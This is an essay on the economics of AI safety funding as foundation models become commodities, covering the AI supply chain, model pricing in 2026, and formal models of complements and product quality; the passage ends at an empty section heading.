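# Who pays for AI safety when foundation models become a commodity

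## The AI supply chain and the work of making it safe

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is a large AI model trained for general use, on which other firms build products. These models are expensive to train but cheap to run, and by 2026 many firms sell them or give them away. Where buyers can swap one model for another, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Safety work also costs money, because somebody has to study how models fail, test each one, and deal with the faults that turn up after release. If the model itself earns almost nothing, this work will go unfunded unless the money comes from elsewhere in the chain of firms between the chip factory and the person who uses the product.

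Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to answer its phone and book appointments. The clinic buys the assistant from a small application firm, which is a firm that builds products on a foundation model. The firm built the assistant on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A host, which is a firm that runs models and sells access to them, serves the model on rented chips. A patient calls about a swollen calf and mentions that she is short of breath. Those can be signs of a blood clot that has reached the lungs, which is an emergency. The assistant tells her it sounds like a strain and offers her an appointment the following week. Who had a reason to prevent that answer, and who pays for it now?

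Sully.ai is part of a real AI supply chain. It sells software "employees", such as an AI receptionist, to hospitals and clinics. Its software used to run on closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its licensed partners. According to Baseten's *How Sully.ai returned 30M+ clinical minutes to healthcare using open-source models*, Sully moved key workloads to open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and cut its cost of inference (running a trained model) by over 90%. Baseten hosts the models on Nvidia chips.

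The dangerous answer in the clinic example is hypothetical, but a Florida pastor's lawsuit of July 2026 alleges something close to it. *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (ARY News, 2026) reports that the pastor says ChatGPT's advice led to a serious health crisis. The advice concerned a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, according to *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* (Bonk, 2026). The clinic's patient faces six companies, while the pastor could sue one that both trained the model and sells the chatbot.

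### From the chip to the clinic

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the recipient is downstream. Starting from 36 model providers, they ran an automated search of public documents and found about 9,700 linked organisations. The layers described below are roles, and many of these organisations fill more than one. For example, a cloud company may also train models and sell applications.

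Chip makers sell processors and the software that makes models run fast on them. Nobody at Nvidia can see what a patient says to a clinic, and no change to a processor would have improved the answer about the calf. Cloud providers buy the chips and rent them out. A provider can see how heavily a customer uses its machines and can cut that customer off, but it has little control over what a model tells anyone. The boundaries between these roles are loose. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates those who make, set up, offer and use infrastructure, and notes that an organisation with its own machine on site can be both user and host.

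The model developer, the firm that trains the foundation model, has the most influence over what the model knows and what it refuses to do. But once someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall that copy or see how it is used, for example by listening to the clinic's calls. It can release a better version and hope that people switch. It also publishes a model card, which describes the model and its test results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a card can pass on information but cannot settle who is responsible for what.

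The developer of a closed model controls the running copy and can repair it for every customer at once. Sully's engineers left closed models partly because of this control. Their paper, *Towards Open-Source Foundational Medical Agents*, describes weekly tests in which the quality of clinical notes fell, in one case around the time a provider announced cheaper serving software. With open weights, an application firm can keep a version it trusts and roll back to it, but a fault stays in the model until the firm or its host deals with it.

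Hosts sell computing time for running models. Baseten handles more than a billion requests a day on 87 clusters across 18 cloud environments, according to Converge Digest's *Baseten raises $1.5 billion to expand AI inference infrastructure*. In the clinic's case, every word of the call would pass through the host's machines. But Baseten stores no inputs or outputs by default, as its *Secure model inference* page states. Healthcare customers have good reason to want that privacy, but it also leaves the host with no record it could check for repeated bad advice.

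Baseten's *Terms and Conditions* put the rest of the burden on the customer. Baseten accepts no responsibility for the safety or accuracy of any model's output. The customer must supply the guardrails and, in healthcare, must have a qualified professional review outputs before anyone acts on them. That review isn't possible when an assistant talks to patients live, so under the contract the application firm would be at fault in the clinic's case. Baseten keeps the right to step in where it believes there is a credible risk of harm, but it has taken on very little duty to watch for such risks.

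The application firm writes the instructions that the model follows, connects it to the clinic's diary, adds filters and keeps the logs. It is the only firm in the chain that can see the model's behaviour and also knows what the product is for. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in such systems, therefore names application logs and the reasons for design choices as the records for holding this firm to account. But even this firm has only a partial view. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, often without the others knowing. If the model then misbehaves, nobody can tell whose instructions caused it.

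The deployer, the organisation that uses the product in its own work, comes last in the chain. The best evidence on what a clinic can see comes from South Yorkshire, where some doctors' surgeries use a phone assistant called Emma, made by QuantumLoopAI (Landymore, *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, 2026). Emma takes messages for staff to read and does not diagnose, so it does less than the assistant in the example. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patients' watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, found that surgeries can set how often a caller must ask before reaching a person, which words transfer the call at once, and which phone numbers skip the machine. Many surgeries did not know they had this control, and their view of what happened on calls was much more limited. One patient in serious pain could not make the system understand her, was told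 to go to A&E, and hung up, but the surgery's figures counted her call as answered.

A surgery can also switch off its AI receptionist, and some have. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* reports that one did so after a woman recovering from a stroke could not get it to understand her and moved to another practice. Yet official advice gives surgeries the heaviest duty. NHS North East London's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) tells practices to carry out the clinical safety assurance themselves, and warns that the telephone supplier and the assistant's supplier will split the job of fixing faults.

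In the clinic's case, the party with the knowledge is not the one with the duty. The fault may be in the model, in which case other products built on it may give the same answer. Or the model may respond well to a question about a swollen calf in an ordinary chat and go wrong only because the application firm told it to keep calls short and offer the next free slot. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this second kind of risk, which comes from how the layers interact and may not appear until the product is in use. It adds that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons.

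At present, the patient is harmed first, because her health suffers. The clinic has to handle complaints and loses staff time, and the application firm may lose a customer. The host and the developer lose almost nothing unless a court holds them liable.

### What a price covers

A commodity is a product whose versions buyers treat as interchangeable, like wheat of a given grade. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, applies the idea to models: no customer will pay more to build on one model than on another that does the same job, so when one seller cuts its price, the rest must follow. How far this has already happened has to be judged from the evidence on prices. Prices stop falling at marginal cost, the cost of serving one more unit, which here means the chip time and electricity for one more phone call. A fixed cost, such as training the model, is paid once no matter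 how much the firm sells. Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that foundation models have a high fixed cost and a very low marginal cost.

Most safety work is on the fixed side, and that is the central difficulty. Write p for the price of a unit, c for its marginal cost, q for the number of units sold, T for the cost of training and S for the cost of safety work. The developer's profit is

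(p − c) × q − T − S.

When competition drives p down to c, the first term vanishes and the developer loses T + S, however much it sells. Cutting S by a million dollars then leaves the developer a million dollars better off, unless the cut drives away customers or damages another of its businesses. The developer's position is worse with open weights, because anyone can download the model for free. The clinic pays the application firm, and some of that money goes to the host and the cloud, but none of it has to reach the firm that trained the model.

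Some safety work is part of marginal cost. A second model that checks every answer before the patient hears it adds a small cost to each call, and a price equal to marginal cost would cover it. But a host that leaves out the check has a lower marginal cost and can undercut the hosts that run it. To keep their customers, those hosts would need buyers to notice the difference and care about it, and buyers who did would no longer treat the two services as interchangeable.

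Another possible source of money for safety is the sale of complements. A complement is a product used together with another, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers do for ink. Cheap models raise demand for chips, which is presumably why NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* advertises the savings that Sully made by leaving closed models. A firm that earns its money on the complement could afford to pay for the safety of a model that earns nothing, though it may not want to.

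Vipra and Korinek expect a few producers to dominate the market for the most advanced models. They have the usual objections to concentration, but they acknowledge that a few large producers might take better account of safety risks, while competition might push firms to release faster and spend less on safety research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also says that markets with high fixed and low marginal costs tend to discourage safety spending. It acknowledges that direct studies of the AI market were lacking, so the claim rests on theory and evidence from other industries.

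Prices also leave out externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside the transaction, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. The patient had no contract with the developer, the host or the application firm, and none of their prices include the cost of her injury. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that firms have less reason to spend on prevention where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The patient's injury is easy to notice but harder to trace through six organisations.

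A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they paid for it, like the light from a lighthouse. A published method for training models to recognise an emergency is a public good because a rival developer can use it the next day.

### Research, testing and incident response

Safety research produces knowledge, such as why models give confident bad advice or how to train them to pass an emergency to a human. The developer pays for each finding once, before it has sold anything, and others can then use the result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this combination of upfront fixed costs and benefits to others probably leads firms to do too little exploratory research. New models raise new questions, so developers have to keep paying for new research.

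A test result applies to one particular model or product, and it goes out of date. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 57.6% on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and 30.0% on a harder version. At the lowest setting, which is faster, it scored 53.0% and 22.8%. An application firm that wants quick replies on the phone may well choose a lower setting, and then the best scores on the card don't describe its product. The scores also don't cover the product's instructions, its link to the diary or its callers' accents. The firm therefore has to test again itself, and repeat the tests after each change, which is why Sully benchmarks weekly.

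Who runs the test also matters. In Sully's own comparison of models on medical coding, gpt-oss-120b scored 57% raw and 98% "adjusted". The arithmetic shows that the adjusted score counts every answer as right unless it is plainly wrong. Sully, the seller, chose that standard, though it may be a sensible one for medical coding.

Firms could share some testing resources. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that governments treat the infrastructure for verifying AI systems as a public good. For example, every firm that sells a phone assistant could use the same set of emergency calls in regional accents, though each would still have to test its own product on them.

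Incident response means detecting a fault after release, reporting it, repairing it and telling the people affected. It shortens the time a fault does harm, and its cost lasts as long as the product is in use. Much of that cost is for staff who must be there whether or not anything goes wrong. Healthwatch Doncaster says that reading what the phone assistant produces, spotting errors, asking for changes and checking that they worked is realistically a full-time job, and that the system went well in the surgeries that gave somebody that job. One practice manager said the system already cost as much as a full-time employee. A surgery that does this properly therefore pays for roughly two posts, and the second is easy to leave unfilled because no supplier bills for it.

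### Ordinary faults and catastrophes

The clinic's accident is an ordinary product fault. Such faults harm one person at a time and happen often enough for someone to count them. The people harmed are customers or patients who can complain, leave or sue, so some of the loss falls on a firm that could have prevented it. Tsoy (2026) builds a formal model of this situation in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the model, accidents cost downstream firms money or damage their reputations, and more safety training makes accidents rarer. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

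Someone could cause a catastrophe by using a model to help make a pathogen that starts an epidemic. The victims would be strangers to every firm in the supply chain. The damage could exceed everything the responsible firm owns, so no court could make it pay in full. This makes the firm judgment-proof, and the threat of damages deters it less than it should. Because such an event is rare or has never happened, a developer with weak safeguards looks just as good to its customers as one with strong safeguards. Baseten's terms require its customers to forbid their own users any activity related to chemical or biological weapons. The clause is sensible, but it relies on the customer to enforce it, and here the customer is a small firm that sells appointment software. Even if complaints eventually lead firms to fix everyday errors, they could still spend almost nothing on preventing a catastrophe.

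## How far foundation models have become a commodity

A product is a commodity if competing versions are of similar quality, buyers can easily switch between them, and the price is near marginal cost. In the second half of 2026, some foundation models met all three conditions and others clearly did not. Whether foundation models are a commodity therefore depends on the model and the work it is used for.

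### Similar quality

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best open-weight model with the best closed one on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. On 1 September the open model scored three points lower, and its list price was 60% of the closed model's. Closed models held the top four places and open models the next four. Epoch AI, a research institute, found on its own index that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

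Gaps in index points are hard to compare over time because the tests change. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, at 57, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests, and Fable 5's score fell from 60 to 50. By early December the best open-weight model was more than ten points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but the new tests may account for part of that gap.

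The lag in days is a steadier measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model, on an index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, led the index with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

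It's less clear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long in each new era to catch the closed model that had opened it. In the latest era that took five or six months. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Both sources put the lag at months, and their different trends can both be right because Cloutier and colleagues measure from a breakthrough, while Raschka measures from whichever closed model first scored as well as each open release.

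The gap also varies by task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 ranked first in blind votes on website code and came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at running tasks in a terminal. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which by the usual formula means winning about 63% of comparisons. Public tests may also overstate how good the open models are. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built, yet they prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better product around Fable and partly to developers training their models to do well on public tests.

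Closed models stayed ahead after the November releases, and buyers who need a frontier model still have good reason to care which one they get. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but finds it weak at software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Fable 5.2 first on the Intelligence Index and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second.

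Models behind the leaders have similar scores. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists ten models from eight Chinese developers, all scoring between 318 and 327 on the index that Raschka used. For most purposes, a buyer could choose among those ten by price.

### Easy switching

OpenRouter gives customers access to many developers' models through one interface, so switching suppliers there takes almost no work. Mozilla reports that Google had led OpenRouter's weekly requests for 51 weeks when DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August. Eight of the ten most-used models that month, ranked by tokens (the fragments of text by which firms bill), were open-weight. In September, DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash reached first place as its usage rose 172% in one week (Mills, 2026, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*). Such rapid shifts suggest that switching is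 inexpensive for customers.

But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models, MIT Sloan reports, and it attracts people who want to switch between models. Even there, with cheaper models always available, the researchers Nagle and Yue found that closed models took close to 80% of tokens and nearly 96% of revenue between May and September 2025. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much revenue per token as open ones.

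Usage has since moved towards open models, though how far revenue has followed is uncertain. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* estimates open models' share at 20% of usage and 4% of revenue, while Mozilla's estimate in July was a third of usage and also 4% of revenue. The 4% looks very much like Nagle and Yue's figure for 2025 carried forward.

Running an open-weight model oneself is harder than renting a closed one. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models and half used both kinds, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had given up on open models mostly blamed the work of running them. A host such as Baseten takes over much of that work, which is one reason a small firm like Sully could switch to open models.

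Large companies may find it harder to switch suppliers. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (roughly, "the bigger the capital spending, the shorter the lead"; 心怡, 2026) reports a claim by Anthropic's finance chief that customers who paid $100 a year ago now pay $500 on average. The article attributes this to switching costs, since a company that has built a model into its daily work wouldn't save enough with a cheaper supplier to pay for rebuilding. Switching costs may explain the increase, but customers who were free to leave at any time would also spend more on a model that had become more useful. Large sellers are meanwhile making it easier to mix models. Google's new agent for office work chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*), and Microsoft has released a small model that routes requests to other models.

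### Price near marginal cost

The input price of OpenAI's cheapest model tier fell by 90% in under three months in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna came out in July at $1 per million input tokens, the same as Anthropic's cheapest model, according to Willison (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI cut the price by about 80%, to the $0.20 listed on its *GPT-5.6 Luna* page. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names cheap Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure. In September the successor, GPT-6 Luna, came out at $0.10 with better test results, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

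OpenAI treated its better models differently. In July it cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by only 20%, to $2 per million input tokens (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*), and did not change the price of its flagship, Sol. By late September OpenAI had a stronger flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and Sol had become the name of its mid-priced model. The new Sol, no longer the best model OpenAI sold, cost half as much as the old one or less.

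Outsiders can't observe marginal cost directly. OpenAI says, in a passage Willison quotes, that better low-level code cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. It cut Luna's price by 80%, so it had either found much bigger savings elsewhere or given up some of its margin.

Whether a model is a commodity is easier to judge when its weights are open, because hosts compete to sell the same product. Artificial Analysis lists more than twenty hosts for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They can differ in speed and reliability, but a host that charges much more than its costs gives the others a reason to undercut it.

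Price rises by Chinese developers are compatible with a commodity market, because a firm that has been selling below cost has to raise its price to reach cost. 心怡 reports that in May 2024 DeepSeek set its price at a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Alibaba then cut prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. For the start-ups, serving a request cost more than the large firms were charging for it. Some dropped out, and the survivors began to raise prices. Zhipu raised its prices by 67% to 100% with GLM-5 in February 2026. DeepSeek multiplied its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 on 16 August, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price, although Zhipu's came earlier.

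Kimi K3 is a harder case. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as the standard price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model is very large and must be expensive to run, but Moonshot may also have charged extra for being the first to offer it. It began selling its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and posted the weights on 4 November, according to EconoTimes, so no other host could download and serve that model for the first twelve days.

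Buyers pay a clear premium for the top models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of one of its test tasks at $2.75 on Claude Fable 5, $0.94 on Kimi K3 and $0.21 on Luna. Plenty of customers paid almost three times as much for Fable 5 as for Kimi K3, for a lead of three index points. Patience reports that Anthropic told investors its revenue had reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% on the second. Revenue doesn't show the margin on each unit, and Mills reports that usage is rising as prices fall. But customers who pay triple are not treating the two models as interchangeable. They pay this premium only for some work, and Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

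### A frontier that moves

The economists Korinek and Vipra expect a few producers to dominate the frontier, but they describe a second tier in which many firms compete hard. When they first wrote, in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead, and at the end of that year OpenAI and Microsoft, which used the same models, took 69% of spending on generative AI. Their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), reports that 14 companies had since passed the original GPT-4, and that the top-ranked model would beat the fifth-ranked one in only 57% of comparisons. They wrote that prices seemed close to those of Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut one another until prices fall to marginal cost. They still thought that economies of scale could concentrate the market later.

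The figures for 2026 mostly fit a market with two tiers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the November rankings, Meta has joined them near the top, and many Chinese developers are a few months behind. But no firm has secured a lasting lead. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and the next-longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A developer can charge a premium for a new level of ability until open-weight models reach it, which in 2026 has taken roughly two to six months.

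A rival view is that control of complementary assets, such as chips, cloud computing and access to customers, matters more than model quality, and that the market will concentrate around whoever owns those assets. 心怡 compares models to crude oil, where the best profits are in pipelines and petrol stations. Korinek and Vipra share part of this worry. They cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, and they are also concerned about vertical integration, where one firm owns several layers of the supply chain.

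Meta's experience supports the rival view. Its Muse Wonder, released in October, is a frontier model, but Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it. DeepSeek's rise on OpenRouter is evidence against that view, since it won users there on price, though those users pay very little. The two accounts can both be true, because Korinek and Vipra's tiers explain what a firm can charge for a model, while complementary assets better explain which firms have money left over.

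### Who gives models away, and who objects

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. 心怡 counts 137 large open models from Chinese developers, about 40% of the world total. Some of these developers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, have cloud businesses that gain when more people run models. Moonshot and Zhipu have no such business, and their revenues are about a hundredth of those of the leading American developers.

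In July 2026 the American firms that sell models sought the government's help. 心怡, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers in Washington about the risks of Chinese open models. On the same day nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block those models. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5 (training on its outputs), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Moonshot denied the charge and credited its own architecture.

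Two days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made his first post on X, an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the investment firm a16z. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, the letter opposed restricting open models in the name of safety. The signatories argued that wide scrutiny makes models more secure and that closed models create single points of failure. They also asked policymakers to expand start-ups' access to computing power and not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful copying.

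Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the first list of signatories. After people noticed, OpenAI signed within a day and Google the day after, and the list grew to 77 in three days. 心怡 doesn't mention Anthropic signing. Mozilla reports that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

Most firms take the side that suits what they sell. According to 心怡, Huang said that free AI is good for hardware, chips and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models and lose pricing power when a free one catches up. OpenAI fits this pattern least well, since it warned about Chinese open models and then signed a letter against restrictions. But it has also released open-weight models, and signing a letter commits it to little. A commercial motive doesn't make the warnings wrong, since a developer still can't recall a model once it has been downloaded.

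In October, Meta launched its best model, Muse Wonder, as a closed model. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, but by December that was Amazon's Ergo. Patience argues that such releases limit what everyone else can charge even if few people use them, because any buyer can threaten to switch.

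### The segments that count as commodities

By December 2026 two segments passed all three tests well enough to count as commodities. The first is the hosting of popular open-weight models, where many firms sell access to identical weights. The second is routine work that any of a dozen models can do, such as summarising documents, sorting messages or taking down a caller's details. Closed models such as GPT-6 Luna also sell in this second segment, but they have to match the price of the open ones. The clinic's phone assistant belongs here too, at least in its buyers' view. But a buyer who compares prices and general test scores won't find out whether these models are equally good at recognising a blood clot.

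Frontier models are not a commodity, because buyers can tell them apart on long agent tasks and expert work and will pay more for the better ones. It is less clear whether products such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, are commodities, because rivals can match the underlying model but customers may be slow to switch.

If the lag stays the same, free models will match Claude Fable 5.2 by the spring or early summer of 2027. The lag could grow, since EconoTimes also reports that American limits on computing power may delay the next models from Moonshot and Zhipu. That would let closed developers charge a premium for the most capable models for longer, but it would not affect prices in the two segments that are already commodities.

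## What happens to quality when one layer is sold at cost

Firms that sell complements of a model, such as cloud computing, gain when the model becomes cheap, but they would not necessarily gain from making it safer. In the 1990s economists studied similar incentives in telephone networks and personal computers, where one firm's product was useful only together with another's.

### Commoditizing a complement

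In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer and entrepreneur Joel Spolsky argued that large companies were funding free software because it was a complement of something they sold. He wrote that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," because when a complement falls to what he calls the commodity price, a company can sell more of its own product and charge more for it.

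Microsoft helped make the personal computer a commodity. When it licensed its operating system to IBM, it kept the right to license the same system to other manufacturers. They copied IBM's machine and drove its price down, and every cheap computer needed an operating system. IBM later spent millions on open-source software because it was turning into a consulting company, and consulting is a complement of business software. Sun Microsystems sold hardware, so it made sense to pay for free software, but it made the mistake of also promoting Java, which lets a program run on anyone's hardware. Spolsky objected that a firm can't make money if it makes both layers cheap.

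The essayist Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, extends the argument to products with many necessary layers. A firm tries to dominate one layer and encourages so much competition in the others that prices there fall to marginal cost. This is cheaper than buying up the whole chain. It also protects the dominant firm, because the firms in the other layers become too numerous and too poor to pay for research that might threaten it. The same lack of money would leave them less able to pay for safety research.

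Gwern asks in a footnote how the other layers will develop the technology the dominant firm wants if they earn almost nothing. Apple apparently has to lend money to its hardware suppliers to get new materials and manufacturing methods, and one such effort, a sapphire screen for the iPhone, ended badly. This is a precedent for a rich firm paying to improve a component when its makers can't afford to. But buyers can easily see the quality of a phone's screen, which may not be true of a model's safety.

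A developer that gives away a model and has no scarce product of its own is in Sun's position. Gwern's example is Stability AI, which paid for the Stable Diffusion image models and released them. Few customers wanted Stability's hosting or custom training, and the gains went to specialised competitors, cheap cloud hosts and hobbyists.

### A cloud firm and a model developer

A small example shows how much a cheap complement is worth. It uses a model that the French economist Cournot published in 1838, which Economides and Salop (1990) set out in *Competition and Integration Among Complements, and Network Market Structure*. Suppose one firm sells cloud computing at a price x and another sells a model at a price y. Customers need one unit of each, and neither firm has any costs. The number of units sold is

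Q = 100 − (x + y).

The cloud firm earns x × (100 − x − y), which is highest when x is half of 100 − y. Likewise, the developer's best price, y, is half of 100 − x. Both conditions hold only when each firm charges 33.3. Customers then pay a combined 66.7 per unit and buy 33.3 units, and each firm earns 1,111.

These prices are high enough to lower the firms' combined profit. When one firm raises its price, the other also loses sales, but the first firm ignores that loss. Economists call this double marginalization. A single owner of both products would charge 50 for the pair, sell 50 units and earn 2,500, compared with the 2,222 that the separate firms earn together.

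If rivals drive the price of the model to zero, the cloud firm raises its own price from 33.3 to 50 and earns the whole 2,500. Customers are better off too, since the total price falls from 66.7 to 50. Economides and Salop find the same pattern when each component has several brands. If one component sells at marginal cost, the other's price rises, but by less than the first one's fell.

Making the model free would raise the cloud firm's profit from 1,111 to 2,500, so the firm would pay up to 1,389 to make that happen. The developer was also earning 1,111, so the cloud firm could buy it for that amount, give the model away, and still be 278 better off. Paying somebody else to release a rival open-weight model might cost less.

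Next, suppose the free model can be made safer, and every customer values the improvement at 2. Demand becomes 102 minus the total price, so the cloud firm charges 51, sells 51 units and earns 2,601, a gain of 101. It would therefore pay up to 101 for the improvement, even though it doesn't sell the model. When both firms were monopolists, the same improvement would have raised each one's profit by only 45, so commoditization has moved the incentive to the cloud firm and made it larger.

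The cloud firm's incentive to pay for the improvement is still smaller than it should be. Customers also gain about 50 from the improvement, because the cloud firm raises its price by only 1. If the improvement cost 120, the total gain to everyone would exceed its cost, but the cloud firm would not pay for it.

If the improvement protects only outsiders, such as people an epidemic might kill, demand stays at 100 and the cloud firm loses whatever it spent, however many lives the improvement saves. The free model has also raised usage from 33.3 units to 50. If each use carries the same small risk to outsiders, the expected harm to them has risen by half.

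The gain of 101 also depends on there being only one cloud firm. If several clouds offer the same improved model on equal terms, competition passes the benefit on to their customers, and each cloud has a reason to let another pay for the improvement. Nvidia, with its position in chips, is closer to the single firm in the example than any cloud is. A complement can also turn into a substitute. Gwern points out that AI helps Google sell search advertising only until people ask a model instead of searching.

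### When a system is as good as its worst part

In the cloud example, somebody simply finds an improvement, whereas Economides and Lehr (1994), in *The Quality of Complex Systems and Industry Structure*, let firms choose how much to spend on quality. They had in mind the American telephone network after the break-up of AT&T, when a long-distance call could pass through several companies' equipment. They assume that a system is only as good as its worst component, just as a call on a crackling local line sounds bad even if the long-distance line is clear. Safety often works the same way. A model that recognises a blood clot doesn't help a patient if the application firm has instructed it to offer everyone the next free appointment.

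Buyers in the model differ in how much they care about quality. A buyer of type t, where t is between 0 and 1, values a system of quality z at t × z and buys it if the price is lower than that. Bringing one component up to quality z costs z²/4. This is a fixed cost, like the cost of safety research, and extra sales cost nothing. Firms choose quality first, then prices.

If one firm makes both components of a system of quality z, its best price is z/2, at which half of the buyers purchase. It earns z/4 and spends z²/2 on quality, so its profit is highest at a quality of 0.25 and a price of 0.125. If separate monopolists make the components, each charges z/3, so the system costs 2z/3 and only a third of buyers purchase it. Each firm earns z/9 and spends z²/4 on quality, so both choose a quality of 0.222. Buyers then pay 0.148, a higher price for a lower-quality system.

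The separate firms choose lower quality because their double markup drives buyers away, leaving fewer people to pay for improvements. The cause isn't a failure to coordinate, since both firms choose the same quality. An extra unit of quality costs the same to provide in either case, but it brings the integrated firm 0.25 in revenue and the separate firms a combined 0.222. *Quality choice and vertical integration* (Economides, 1999) proves that separate monopolists choose lower quality whatever the spread of buyers' tastes. The result also holds when a system's quality is close, but not exactly equal, to that of its worst part.

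Economides and Lehr compare several ways of organising the industry:

| Who supplies the two components | Quality | Price | Share of buyers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who must cover costs | 0.375 | 0.094 | 75% |
| One integrated monopolist | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| Two separate monopolists | 0.222 | 0.148 | 33% |
| Two integrated rivals | 0.253 and 0.048 | 0.108 and 0.010 | 53% and 26% |

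Splitting the monopolist in two lowers quality by 0.028, but the monopolist's quality was already 0.125 below the planner's. Putting the whole chain under one owner therefore closes only a small part of the gap. The last row shows that competition need not ruin quality. The better of the two integrated rivals offers slightly higher quality than the monopolist, and both rivals make a profit because their products differ.

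Suppose instead that one firm makes component A and two firms make equally good versions of component B. Buyers take the cheaper version, so the two firms undercut each other until the price of B reaches its marginal cost, which is zero. Neither can then recover what it spent on quality. Firms that foresee this spend nothing on quality, and neither does the maker of A, because the system can't be better than its B. The quality of both components falls to the minimum that any product has. A commodity model could still be quite good at that minimum, but firms would have no reason to pay for anything better.

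Firms try to avoid selling at cost. Economides and Lehr find that, in equilibrium, when the maker of A must charge everyone the same price, one of the rivals drops out, the other two firms act as separate monopolists, and quality returns to 0.222. Something similar may have happened in China, where some start-ups left the price war of 2024 and the survivors later raised their prices. Open weights make the recovery harder, because a developer's published models remain free to download after it goes out of business. The survivors have to offer improvements on those old models that buyers will pay for.

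The worst-component assumption doesn't fit every kind of safety work. If a host runs a second model that filters out dangerous answers, the system can be safer than the model underneath. A firm that still earns a margin can then spend money on its own layer to make up for a careless supplier. But no filter can repair instructions that a later firm adds, and some models run on machines with no filter installed.

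### Who keeps the gain from a better component

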